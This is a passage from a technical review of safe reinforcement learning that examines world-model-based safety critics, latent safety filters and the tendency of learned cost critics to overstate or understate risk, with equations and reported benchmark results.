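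Hogewind and colleagues tested the benefit of the latent state by comparing a policy that received it with one that received a short window of recent observations and actions. On a navigation task with many obstacles, both policies stayed within the cost budget, but the one with the latent state earned more reward. This supports inferring a state first, but the evidence comes from one task and concerns only the policy's input. Training on ten-step sequences is also a limitation, because the objective doesn't reward the encoder for retaining information about an obstacle for more than ten steps.

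### Training the critic on imagined trajectories

As and colleagues go further and train the critics on imagined trajectories in a method called LAMBDA. Starting from a latent state that the encoder inferred from real data, the current policy chooses actions and the transition predicts what follows. After $H$ steps, the critic's estimate $V_c$ stands in for the rest of the future. The training target for each step combines the predicted costs $\hat c_t$ with the critic's own estimates:

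$$C_t=\hat c_t+\gamma\big((1-\beta)\,V_c(z_{t+1})+\beta\,C_{t+1}\big),\qquad C_H=V_c(z_H).$$

The target is a one-step bootstrap when $\beta=0$, and when $\beta=1$ it sums all the predicted costs and uses the critic only for the final state. Increasing $\beta$ therefore makes the target depend more on the model and less on the critic's estimates for nearby states. Critic errors still affect the target at any $\beta$, because every imagined trajectory ends with a critic estimate.

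Errors in the model are dangerous for a different reason. Training pushes the policy towards actions that the model predicts to be safe and rewarding, including those for which the prediction is wrong. LAMBDA therefore uses several plausible models instead of one. It tracks how the network's weights vary over successive training updates, fits a normal distribution to them, and draws five sets of weights from it. Each of the five models generates trajectories from the same starting state with the same policy. The highest of the five cost estimates becomes the target for the cost critic, and the highest of the five reward estimates becomes the target for the reward critic. If $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the expected sums of rewards and costs under a model with weights $\theta$, the problem is

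$$\max_\pi\,\max_{\theta} J_r(\pi,\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{\theta'} J_c(\pi,\theta')\le d .$$

Suppose the five models predict cost returns of 12, 15, 18, 22 and 31, and the budget is 25. The average of 19.6 would satisfy the constraint, but LAMBDA uses 31, which makes the policy more cautious. It also uses the highest predicted reward, which is meant to encourage exploration. The highest cost and the highest reward can come from different models, so the agent may plan for a combination that is unlikely under all five.

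The true cost can exceed the highest of the five estimates. If it behaved like a sixth draw from the same distribution, this would happen one time in six. Using the highest estimate also doesn't protect against an error that all five models share, which is quite possible because they come from a single training run on the same data.

Yarden As and colleagues compared LAMBDA with a version that averages over the five models, and found that LAMBDA's policies were safer and earned more reward. Averaging removed both the optimistic reward estimate and the pessimistic cost estimate, so the comparison doesn't show how much the pessimistic cost estimate contributed. In another test, they kept the dynamics model but replaced the policy and critics with a planner that searched over short action sequences and rejected unsafe ones. The planner did considerably worse, which they attribute to the missing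 critics. This suggests that a dynamics model doesn't replace a critic, at least when imagined trajectories are short.

LAMBDA met the usual cost budget in all six of its benchmark tasks by the end of training, but still violated constraints while learning. Yarden As and colleagues suggest that building known safety rules into the model might prevent this, but leave open how to do it.

### Looking ahead before each action

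An agent can also use the model while it acts. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, generate many candidate action sequences at every step, some at random and some from a policy that seeks only reward, and predict the outcome of each. For a plan of $H$ steps in an episode of length $L$, they scale the predicted cost up to a whole episode:

$$\hat C=\frac{L}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^t\,\hat c_t .$$

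A plan counts as safe if $\hat C$ is below the budget. If there are enough safe plans, the planner keeps those with the highest predicted reward. Otherwise, it keeps the plans with the lowest $\hat C$. It then samples new plans close to the ones it kept, repeats this several times, and executes the first action of the resulting plan.

This test is much stricter than the budget, which allows a total cost of 25 over a 1,000-step episode. One harmful step in a 15-step plan scales up to a cost of about 67 per episode, so the plan fails. Only plans with a total predicted cost below about 0.4 pass. However, a plan that ends one step before an unavoidable crash passes, because its predicted cost is 0.

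Huang and colleagues leave the cost critic out of this test to avoid its errors. In another version of their method, they use the critic to rank the plans that pass, scoring each by its predicted reward minus a Lagrangian penalty on long-term cost. This balances errors in the short-term cost predictions against errors in the critic. Planning at every step is slow, so for machines that must react quickly, they also train a policy on imagined 15-step trajectories and use it without a planner.

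*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) uses imagined trajectories to decide which policy controls the agent. To show why a critic is needed, it gives the example of a robot that steps onto a conveyor belt leading into acid. Looking two steps ahead does not reveal the acid, but a critic can learn that the belt itself is dangerous.

Before each action, their model generates 512 trajectories of 15 steps with the task policy. They sum the discounted predicted costs along each trajectory and add the critic's estimate for the last state. A trajectory counts as unsafe if this total is at least $\gamma^{29}C$, the discounted cost of a violation 30 steps ahead, where $C$ is the undiscounted cost. The task policy keeps control only if at least 99% of the trajectories are safe. Otherwise a backup policy, trained only to lower the cost, takes over.

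The threshold makes the critic less useful than it could be, because it suits a single trajectory, in which a violation either occurs or does not, while the critic estimates an average over many possible futures. With $\gamma=0.999$, the threshold is $0.97C$, so the critic can make an otherwise harmless trajectory count as unsafe only if it predicts that a violation soon after the trajectory ends is almost certain. A 50% chance of a violation just after the last imagined step, with no danger later, would give $0.5C$ and count as safe.

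Shielding reduced violations during training in both Atari games tested. In *Assault*, a shooting game, violations fell from 11,726 to 8,579, and the best score rose from 34,753 to 57,504. In *Seaquest*, where a submarine must also manage its oxygen, violations fell from 15,697 to 4,889, but the best score fell from 11,400 to 7,040. Goodall and Belardinelli trained each agent only once and call the results preliminary. Their bound on the error in the estimated share of safe trajectories assumes that the model predicts the game perfectly. With 512 trajectories, the standard error from sampling is at most 2.2 percentage points, so errors in the model are probably the larger problem.

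### Latent safety filters

The critics in LAMBDA and SafeDreamer estimate the constraint costs of the policy being trained, so they cannot serve as general-purpose filters for other controllers. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) instead estimates whether the machine could still avoid failure if it took the best available actions. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes this from known equations of motion. The paper's latent safety filter replaces those equations with a learned dynamics model, so engineers can apply it to failures that are hard to describe mathematically, such as spilling the contents of a bag.

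They first train the dynamics model on recorded behaviour. They then label observations as safe or failed and fit a classifier $\ell(z)$ to the latent states by minimising

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{safe}}\,\max\{0,\;\delta-\ell(z)\}\;+\;\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{failed}}\,\max\{0,\;\delta+\ell(z)\}.$$

The loss is zero when every safe observation scores at least $\delta$ and every failed one at most $-\delta$. The classifier recognises only failures that have already happened. To recognise those that are now unavoidable, Nakamura and colleagues solve the discounted safety equation of Fisac and colleagues on imagined trajectories, with $\ell$ in place of the measured margin:

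$$V(z)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(z)+\gamma\min\Big\{\ell(z),\;\max_a\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}.$$

The filter predicts the latent state that the proposed action would lead to. If that state's value is too low, the filter switches to the policy that best avoids unsafe states.

Two details make $V$ weaker than the worst-case margin $M$. First, the equation averages over random outcomes, so an action that leads to a value of 1 with probability 0.6 and to $-1$ with probability 0.4 has an average of 0.2 and looks safe. Nakamura and colleagues mention that one could use the worst of several samples instead. Second, $\ell$ is a classifier's score and not a distance, so it is unclear how large a safety margin should be. In theory the filter should intervene at 0, but they used thresholds of 0.4 and 0.3.

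### A test against a known unsafe set

Learned critics are rarely compared with an exact answer because one is seldom available. Nakamura and colleagues chose a problem that a grid solver can handle. A simulated car drives at a constant 1 metre per second and can go straight or turn at a fixed rate to either side. It must avoid a round obstacle of radius 0.5 metres. The state has only three variables, two for position and one for heading.

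The latent filter received the heading and a 128-by-128-pixel camera image, but not the position. Its dynamics model was trained on 2,000 recorded trajectories with random actions, and the safety labels came from the simulator's true state. Nakamura and colleagues also used the same method to train a second network on the true state, the true dynamics and the true distance to the obstacle. The table compares both with the exact solution.

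| Result | Network with the true state | Latent filter |
|---|---|---|
| Safe state classified as safe | 77.1% | 75.9% |
| Unsafe state classified as safe | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Safe state classified as unsafe | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe state classified as unsafe | 20.9% | 21.7% |
| F1 score | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| Avoidable crashes avoided | 246 of 250 | 240 of 250 |

The latent filter was almost as accurate overall as the network given the true state, and it erred more on the side of caution. It missed about 1.4% of the unsafe states, compared with 5% for the other network, and wrongly rejected 2.7% of the safe ones, compared with 1%. The F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses into one number, makes both look slightly better because it treats "safe" as the class to detect. With "unsafe" as that class, the score would be about 0.95 for the latent filter and 0.96 for the network given the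 true state.

The last row reports a test of the avoidance policy rather than the classification. Nakamura and colleagues started the car from 250 states from which the exact solution guarantees safety. The latent filter's policy crashed from ten of them, so the filter was better at recognising danger than at escaping it.

This is strong evidence that a latent critic can approximate an exact reachability value, but the conditions were favourable. The obstacle never moved, the random actions covered the possible behaviour well, and the image and heading together probably determined the whole state. When the model's training data contained no right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. This error was cautious because the missing data would have shown a way to avoid the obstacle. If the data had lacked a type of failure, the filter would probably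 have missed that danger.

### Toppling blocks and spilled sweets

In a harder simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. The arm was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks, so a rule against collisions would not have worked. In one recorded failure, the classifier marked only the last image, at step 28, as a failure. The latent value was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip.

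Nakamura and colleagues also trained a critic on the same latent states and failure labels to estimate the SQRL target, the discounted probability of failure. The comparison is unusually informative because the two filters differ mainly in the quantity they estimate. Each filter ran for 50 trials.

| Filter | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
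| SQRL critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The SQRL critic was very sensitive to its threshold, and its stricter setting stopped the robot from working without preventing many more failures. The latent filter's advantage over the looser setting is less certain, since the filter had 10 failures (20%) and the looser setting had 14 (28%). Nakamura and colleagues also chose the latent filter's threshold of 0.4 and do not report results for other values.

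The next experiment used a real robot arm that picked up an open bag of Skittles. The dynamics model learned from 1,300 recordings, of which 1,000 used random actions, 150 were careful demonstrations and 150 were demonstrations with spills. It had no image decoder. It used a fixed, pretrained vision network as its encoder and learned to predict that network's output for the next image.

A controller that had learned a bad way to grasp the bag spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four runs, it spilled only one sweet. The filter did not hinder a good controller, which spilled one sweet over its 15 runs with or without it. The same filter stopped a human operator from jerking the bag upwards.

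The filter still worked with Skittles bags of other colours but failed to prevent spills with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the vision network represented the M&M's bags as similar to Skittles bags, but the transition model had never learned how stiffer bags behave. They also note that the method has no formal safety guarantee, because errors in the model, the classifier and the value function can combine.

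### Where the safety labels enter

Later latent filters keep the same equation, and *When World Models Lie* (2026) uses it as the starting point for dealing with wrong predictions. Each new constraint requires a new value function, which is inconvenient. *AnySafe* (2025) avoids this by training one filter for many possible constraints, so a user can specify what to avoid with an image.

Researchers disagree more about how the safety labels should shape the latent state. Some fit a classifier to a finished dynamics model. Others let the classifier's loss adjust the whole model, as in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025). A third option is to leave the model unchanged and train a separate encoder on the safety labels. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) compared all three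 on a visual navigation task with the same planner.

If an encoder gives a safe and an unsafe situation the same latent state, no filter can distinguish them, and a cautious filter must block both. Mootz and colleagues measure this overlap by grouping similar latent states and actions into cells, then calculating the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. If 120 of 1,000 safe transitions lie in such cells, the overlap is 12%. They prove that if a filter treats everything in a cell alike and blocks every recorded unsafe transition, the share of safe transitions it blocks is at least as large as the overlap.

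The separate encoder had the lowest overlap. When Mootz and colleagues calibrated the three filters to the same limit on accepted unsafe actions, the one with the separate encoder refused the fewest safe actions and let the planner reach the most goals. So a latent state that is good for planning is not necessarily the best input for a safety critic. But the overlap depends on cell size, and shrinks to zero if each cell contains only one transition, so it is useful only for comparing encoders at the same cell size. A separate encoder also cannot recover information that the observations lack.

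### Video models for large robot policies

By 2026, researchers had applied the idea to vision-language-action models, large networks that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. *SafeDojo* (2026) describes how to improve such a policy inside an action-conditioned video model, which predicts the next eight video frames from the current ones and eight proposed arm movements. Repeating this prediction produces an imagined trajectory. One network estimates from the predicted frames whether the task is succeeding. Another, the safety head, uses the current latent state and the proposed movements to estimate the probability of hitting an obstacle at each of the next eight steps.

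The safety head is a critic with a short horizon and does not bootstrap. Instead, the 16 highest contact probabilities along the trajectory are averaged to give its cost $c_i$. The policy generates 16 trajectories from the same start, and training favours those with a high value of

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}-\eta\,\frac{c_i-\bar c}{\sigma_c},$$

where $r_i$ is the predicted task success, and the means and standard deviations are those of the group. The multiplier $\eta$ rises when the average cost exceeds 0.2. For each group of four tasks, the video model and the safety head learned from 1,500 simulated trajectories, half of them with collisions.

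The table shows results for 16 simulated tasks with an obstacle close to the target object. All the methods started from the same policy.

| Method | Task completed | Completed without collision | No collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 52.1% | 39.0% | 63.9% |
| Barrier-function filter (AEGIS) | 32.4% | 28.5% | 81.5% |
| Constrained training without a dynamics model (SafeVLA) | 54.3% | 45.0% | 71.3% |
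| Video model without a cost constraint (WMPO) | 60.6% | 44.9% | 64.4% |
| *SafeDojo* | 64.5% | 53.3% | 72.8% |

The new method safely completed 8 percentage points more tasks than SafeVLA, the next best. Almost all of this gain came from completing more tasks, because the share of episodes without a collision was only 1.5 points higher. The cost constraint seems to reduce collisions, since WMPO also trains in a video model and collided more often. In a layout absent from training, with obstacles farther from the target but in the robot's path, the lead over SafeVLA in safe completions shrank to 0.1 points (49.6% against 49.5%), and SafeVLA collided slightly less often.

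The advantage was much larger on real robots. Over five tasks with ten trials each, the new method completed 70% of the trials without touching the obstacle, compared with 36% for SafeVLA. WoVR, which also trains in a video model but without a cost constraint, completed 66% of the trials, only 22% safely. All the collision examples came from simulation, so the real robots did not have to hit anything during training.

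The safety head was fairly accurate on trajectories that the video model generated from new data. Given one step with contact and one without, it rated the step with contact as riskier in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the group of tasks. However, a policy with a low predicted cost could still be unsafe. On one task, the average predicted cost after training was 0.10, half the permitted 0.2, but the final policy hit the obstacle in 28% of episodes.

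An experiment on the same task also suggests that the safety head gains little from predicted latent states. When its input was the current latent state and the proposed movements, the policy completed 48% of episodes safely. Adding the predicted states raised this only to 50%, and using the predictions alone reduced it to 36%. *SafeDojo* attributes these results to errors that accumulate in the predicted states and make the risk estimates noisier.

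## Whether learned critics understate or overstate the risk

In *SafeDojo*, one policy often hit the obstacle even though its predicted cost was low. A policy trained to lower the estimated cost can do so by becoming safer or by finding actions whose risk the critic underestimates. Other parts of training push the estimates up. For example, SQRL's critic would overestimate the risk of careful actions if it learned from the data of an earlier, more random policy. Such overestimates can stop the machine from doing its task.

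### How choosing the lowest estimate creates a bias

Suppose an agent has two actions, each with a true cost of 1. The critic's estimate for each action is too high or too low by 0.5, with equal probability and independently of the other. Each estimate is therefore correct on average. In three of the four equally likely cases, at least one estimate is 0.5, and in the fourth both are 1.5. The lower estimate averages $(3\times 0.5+1.5)/4=0.75$, although the agent pays 1 whichever action it takes. With ten such actions, the average of the lowest estimate is 0.501. In general, if the errors $\epsilon_a$ average zero,

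$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_a\big(Q_c(s,a)+\epsilon_a\big)\Big]\le \min_a Q_c(s,a).$$

The minimum can be part of the training target. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, would train a cost critic towards $c_t+\gamma\min_a f(s_{t+1},a)$, so each state's target includes the understatement from the next state. If taking the minimum adds an understatement of 0.25 at every step and $\gamma=0.9$, the estimates end up 2.25 too low.

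Most safety critics are trained on targets that use the current policy's next action rather than a minimum over actions. But policy training favours actions with low cost estimates, so the policy comes to select low estimates much as a minimum would. In the example, the average estimate is 1 for a policy that picks an action at random and 0.75 for one that has learned to pick the lower-rated action. Bootstrapping then spreads this error to earlier states too.

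This second bias arises only while the policy responds to the cost estimate. If a Lagrange multiplier is 0, the cost critic doesn't affect the policy, so training doesn't push the policy toward the critic's errors. Experience also corrects some of the errors, because an agent that takes an action whose cost the critic understates will record the true cost. Overstated costs stay uncorrected while the agent avoids the actions concerned, so exploration can leave more overstatement than understatement among those actions.

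Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain why estimation errors do more damage in a cost critic than in a reward critic. Even very inaccurate reward estimates can improve the policy if they rank the actions correctly. A cost estimate also has to be on the right side of the budget. If the true cost return is 30, the estimate 20 and the budget 25, the Lagrange multiplier falls when it should rise. A safety filter's estimates likewise have to be on the right side of its threshold.

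### Comparisons with measured costs

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, compared measured costs with the cost critics' estimates in two standard methods, Constrained Policy Optimization and PID Lagrangian. PID Lagrangian uses a multiplier that responds to the size and trend of the violation as well as to its accumulated total. They measured the true values by averaging discounted costs over 1,000 episodes run with the current policy. Both critics consistently and significantly underestimated costs during training across several simulated environments.

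Wu and colleagues had already found, using averages over 100 episodes, that the Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic severely understated the risk. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain such consistent gaps. If the discounted cost return had a standard deviation of 5 across episodes, the standard error would be 0.5 for 100 episodes and 0.16 for 1,000.

The comparisons show that the critics in these systems understate risk, but they do not establish why. Both papers attribute the understatement to the selection of low estimates. However, a network whose initial estimates are close to zero also understates the risk of costly states until it has learned about them, and Gao and colleagues note that random initial values are likely to be too low for such states. A critic that lags behind a policy whose costs are rising would also understate risk.

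### Raising the estimates

A simple remedy is to train two cost critics and use the higher estimate. In the two-action example, if all four errors are independent, the higher estimate for each action is 1.5 with probability 3/4. The minimum over the two actions then averages 1.06, a slight overstatement. If both critics make the same errors, the average is still 0.75. Gao and colleagues found that this remedy reduced the understatement but did not remove it. They attribute the remaining understatement to correlation between the two networks.

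Wu and colleagues train several critics from different initial weights and estimate cost as the mean of their predictions plus $k$ standard deviations. Suppose five critics predict costs of 18, 20, 22, 24 and 26 for a policy with a budget of 25. The mean is 22 and the standard deviation is 2.8, so the corrected estimate is 23.4 with $k=0.5$, which is within the budget, and 27.7 with $k=2$, which exceeds it. The correction prevented understatement in their tests, but it rules out some policies that are safe and earn more reward.

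To reduce this loss, they replace the multiplier $\lambda$ in the policy's objective with

$$\tilde\lambda=\max\big\{0,\ \lambda-\kappa\,(d-\hat Q_c)\big\},$$

where $\hat Q_c$ is the corrected cost estimate and $\kappa$ a positive constant. With $\lambda=1$, $\kappa=0.1$ and $d=25$, the weight is 1.5 at an estimated cost of 30 and 0.5 at 20. The penalty therefore reacts at once, without waiting for $\lambda$ to change. This keeps the policy near the budget, where it collects more data. The critics then come to agree with each other, and the safety margin shrinks. In two example tasks, the costs during training became steadier and moved closer to the limit.

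Understatement can be harder to correct when the agent learns only from recorded data, because it cannot try an action whose cost is understated and observe the true cost. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) also adds a multiple of the standard deviation in this setting, and acknowledges that this narrows the choice of policies. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) describes a more selective method that raises the average estimate above a set level only for unsafe actions and actions missing from the data.

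### A memory of dangerous states

Gao and colleagues also raise the estimates selectively, with a method called MICE (memory-driven intrinsic cost estimation). It stores states in which the previous policy incurred a cost, and compresses each one with a fixed random projection $f$. A new state receives an extra cost that depends on its distance from the ten nearest stored states $s_i$:

$$c^I=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{\xi}{\|f(s)-f(s_i)\|^2+\xi}},\qquad \xi=0.001 .$$

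If all ten are at a distance of 0.1, the extra cost is 0.95, and if they are at a distance of 1, it is 0.10. The method rescales this number, multiplies it by a factor $\beta$, and adds the result to the observed cost in the critic's training target. This raises the target for states near past violations, even if the critic's own estimates no longer reflect those violations. MICE raises $\beta$ when the critic's estimate is below the costs measured along recent trajectories, and lowers it when the estimate is above them.

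With this correction, the critic's error was close to zero. On four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit, MICE violated constraints less than the methods it built on and earned similar or higher reward. In the running tasks, it stayed within the cost budget throughout training.

Replacing the memory with a constant extra cost of 3, 5 or 15 lowered the reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. This supports the view that caution has to be targeted at dangerous states, since a constant adds the same cost to safe ones.

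Gao and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the correct values, but the proof assumes that the agent visits every state in a finite table infinitely often and that the extra cost fades to zero. The proof therefore does not show that the memory produces the right correction earlier in training, when the agent needs it.

### Setting the multiplier from measured costs

Earlier work used the critic's average estimate to set the Lagrange multiplier. Hogewind and colleagues considered doing the same in Safe SLAC, their method for learning from camera images, but decided against it. In their experiments, bias in the critic was enough to prevent the agent from learning a safe policy, and standard techniques against such bias did not help. They suspect the bias comes from the hidden state, the use of data from older policies, and one-step targets. They don't report whether the estimates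 were too high or too low.

They solved this by updating the multiplier with the undiscounted cost measured in each training episode. The critic still determines which actions the policy prefers, but it is no longer used to check whether the policy meets its budget. Suppose the critic's estimates are 70% of the true cost everywhere. If those estimates also set the multiplier, and discounting is ignored, a budget of 25 permits a true cost of about 36. With measured costs, the multiplier rises to compensate for the error until the true cost is 25.

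Using measured costs to adjust the multiplier corrects only errors that leave the differences between actions roughly in proportion. If the critic rates a dangerous shortcut as safer than a detour, a larger multiplier pushes the policy further towards the shortcut. Measured costs also do not correct a safety filter, because the filter uses the critic's estimate for each action. The multiplier also needs a suitable step size. In a task with a four-legged robot, Safe SLAC ended slightly above the cost limit until Hogewind and colleagues tripled the step size, which made the policy safer but lowered its reward.

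### Penalising high estimates

Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, are more concerned about overstated risk, which would discourage useful exploration. Their method multiplies the reward by a weight that depends on $C$, the cost so far in the episode plus the critic's estimate of future cost. With their example settings, which include a budget of 25, the weight is approximately

$$1-3^{\,C-25}.$$

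It is close to 1 for most values below the budget, 0.67 at 24, 0 at 25 and $-2$ at 26. An overstatement of 2 near the budget can therefore turn an acceptable action into one with a large penalty. An understatement of the same size can do the reverse.

Zhang and Guo cap the estimate at the budget and add a penalty $\nu f^2$ to the critic's squared error. If the targets for a state average $y$, the best output is then $y/(1+\nu)$ instead of $y$. The reduction looks harmless for a small $\nu$, but it compounds under bootstrapping. For a steady cost $c$ per step, the estimate settles at

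$$f=\frac{c}{1+\nu-\gamma}.$$

With $c=0.025$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the true value is 2.5, but a penalty of only $\nu=0.01$ halves the estimate to 1.25. The penalty also lowers estimates that are already correct or too low, so engineers should check that the critic overstates the cost before applying the penalty.

### Conservative safety critics and their price

ConDR controls the direction of its error by penalising residuals of one sign, but this requires equations of motion. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, raise a bootstrapped estimate of the failure probability instead. They minimise

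$$\alpha\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[f(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}[f(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(f(s,a)-y)^2\big],$$

where $D$ is the recorded data and $y$ the bootstrapped target. The first term raises the estimates for actions the current policy would choose, and the second lowers them for recorded actions. For a fixed target and a finite set of actions, setting the derivative to zero gives

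$$f(s,a)=y+\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{D(a\mid s)}-1\right).$$

Suppose braking makes up 80% of the actions in the data and swerving 20%, while the current policy brakes 40% of the time and swerves 60%. With $\alpha=0.1$, the estimate for swerving rises by 0.2 and the estimate for braking falls by 0.05. Averaged over the policy's choices, the estimate rises by 0.10. The critic's estimates are therefore cautious for the policy as a whole, and especially for actions the policy has recently started to favour, but they can understate the risk of an individual action, such as braking here.

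As in SQRL, the agent rejects sampled actions whose estimate exceeds a threshold. Here the threshold is $(1-\gamma)$ times the difference between the permitted failure rate and the rate measured in the previous round. With $\gamma=0.99$, a permitted rate of 3% and a measured rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.0002. If the measured rate exceeds the permitted one, the threshold is negative, and no valid probability can fall below it.

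Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the failure rate of each new policy is at most

$$\chi+\zeta+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\gamma\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_C-\Delta\right).$$

Here $\chi$ is the permitted rate, $\zeta$ is the sampling error in the measured rate, and $\Delta$ is the average overstatement. $\delta$ limits how much one update may change the policy, and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest change in expected risk, over all states, from following the new policy for one step. At $\gamma=0.99$, an average overstatement of 0.001 lowers the bound by 0.1. But with $\delta=0.01$, the policy change raises the bound by about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$. Unless $\epsilon_C$ is tiny or the overstatement offsets this increase, the bound exceeds 1 and provides no guarantee.

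In simulated tasks that included navigating around traps, pushing objects and walking on four legs, the method reduced failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with comparable or better reward. Some failures occurred even when the permitted failure rate was zero, because the critic was inaccurate early in training and needed failures to learn from. Stricter limits also slowed the improvement in reward, as a second theorem predicts.

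### Adding caution where the critic is uncertain

By 2026, researchers were trying to reduce the side effects of this caution. In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) argue that conservative critics often inflate risk estimates or make them nearly uniform across actions. If every action has an estimated risk between 0.90 and 0.92, the policy receives almost no information about which actions are safer, and learning can stall.

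The Uncertain Safety Critic adjusts the strength of the conservative term for each recorded action. An influence score $u$ measures how strongly that example would affect the critic's parameters, which indicates how uncertain the critic is about it. The term's weight is $\log(1+u)$, doubled if the predicted cost is above the batch average. A familiar, low-cost action with $u=0.01$ has a weight of 0.01, while an unfamiliar, high-cost one with $u=10$ has a weight of 4.8. For the most uncertain examples, the method also trains the critic on cost targets interpolated from similar, more certain ones.

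In the published formula, the conservative term raises the critic's estimate for the recorded action relative to random alternatives, whereas the term that Bharadhwaj and colleagues use lowers it. Raising the estimate should make known dangers stand out more clearly, but does not by itself make the critic cautious about untried actions.

The table gives the average reward per episode, with the average cost in brackets. The first four tasks involve driving, the fifth a robot arm and the last a running robot with a speed limit.

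| Task (cost limit) | No safety critic | Ordinary critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain Safety Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 (1.0) | 6.57 (1.05) | 6.60 (1.02) | 6.56 (1.03) | 6.55 (0.96) |
| CarGoal2 (5.0) | 8.74 (5.36) | 7.54 (5.65) | 8.65 (5.28) | 8.84 (5.05) |
| CarButton1 (5.0) | 6.20 (9.50) | 5.12 (5.96) | 5.48 (5.57) | 6.38 (6.01) |
| CarButton2 (5.0) | 7.51 (10.30) | 2.48 (4.04) | 6.45 (6.49) | 7.69 (6.32) |
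| FetchReach (5.0) | −4.36 (8.19) | 1.98 (3.18) | −1.53 (3.91) | 3.92 (3.20) |
| HalfCheetah (0.1) | 5.71 (21.82) | 3.19 (0.32) | 4.13 (2.71) | 3.76 (0.20) |

The new critic had a lower cost than the conservative one in five of the six tasks and a higher reward in four. But it exceeded the limit in four tasks, and many of the differences are small compared with the spread of the results. In CarGoal2, for example, the costs were 5.05 and 5.28, with standard deviations of 1.27 and 1.44. Bethell and colleagues report a reduction in violations of about 40%, which matches the two button tasks, where the comparison is with an agent without a safety critic.

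The table only partly supports their criticism of conservative critics. The agent earned more reward with the conservative critic than with the ordinary one in four tasks, so the conservative critic did not generally stop it from learning. Cost was also higher with the conservative critic in four tasks, which is surprising for a more cautious method. Flattened estimates could explain this, because a critic that gives actions similar risk estimates does little to steer the policy toward the safer ones.

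A comparison of the critics' risk maps in CarGoal2 supports this explanation. The error in the slope of the estimates was 0.58 for the ordinary critic, 1.95 for the conservative one and 0.10 for the new one. But the conservative critic had the smallest error in the contrast between safe and unsafe areas, at 0.04, compared with 0.09 for the ordinary critic and 0.08 for the new one. A policy learns from the slope, but a filter mainly needs the contrast, so a conservative critic may be reasonable for a filter even if it guides training poorly.

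### Rare, large costs

Even a critic that estimates the average cost perfectly can hide rare, very costly episodes. To account for them, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), a method from 2021, uses the same kind of average as *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, taken over the worst share $\beta$ of outcomes. This average is known as the conditional value at risk:

$$\text{CVaR}_\beta=\frac1\beta\int_{1-\beta}^{1}F^{-1}(\tau)\,d\tau ,$$

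where $F^{-1}(\tau)$ is the cost that a share $\tau$ of episodes does not exceed. With $\beta=1$, it is the ordinary average.

A distributional critic can learn the quantile function $F^{-1}$ by weighting its errors unequally. For $\tau=0.9$, the loss weights an underestimate nine times as heavily as an equally large overestimate, so the estimate settles where about a tenth of the targets exceed it. The critic can still be wrong about the tail because its training data contains few high-cost episodes.

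Miranda and Bernardino, in *Distributional Safety Critic for Stochastic Latent Actor-Critic*, added a distributional critic to Safe SLAC. They wanted to set the multiplier from the worst outcomes, as WCSAC does, but updates based on stored data were unstable and often led to unsafe policies. They therefore went back to setting it from measured episode costs, and used only the mean of the learned distribution to train the policy. They acknowledge that this gives the agent no special aversion to rare harm.

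On two easier navigation tasks, the new agent earned 1.24 and 1.56 times the reward of an unconstrained agent and kept its cost within the budget. LAMBDA, which uses five sampled dynamics models, earned 1.08 and 1.28 times the unconstrained reward. On a task with more hazards, the new agent earned only 0.01 times the unconstrained reward, compared with 0.90 for LAMBDA, and slightly exceeded the cost budget. Miranda and Bernardino suspect that the critic began to overstate the cost in harder tasks, but they did not compare its estimates with measured costs.

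Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, use a distributional critic to counter understated costs. They pool the estimates of several cost critics at different values of $\tau$ and drop the lowest before averaging. For a pool of 0, 0, 2, 4, 10 and 20, the average is 6, and dropping the two lowest raises it to 9. This is cautious, but when costs vary between episodes, it overstates the average cost even if every critic is accurate. Li, Kooij and Spaan also warn that their limits on exploration are unreliable early in training, when the cost estimates are still poor.

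### Measuring the direction of the error

With a simulator, engineers can measure the direction of the error in their own system. They should freeze the policy and the critic, start the simulator from $m$ recorded states $s_i$, take an action $a_i$ in each and then follow the policy. If $G_i$ is the measured cost return, the average error is

$$\hat b=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(f(s_i,a_i)-G_i\big).$$

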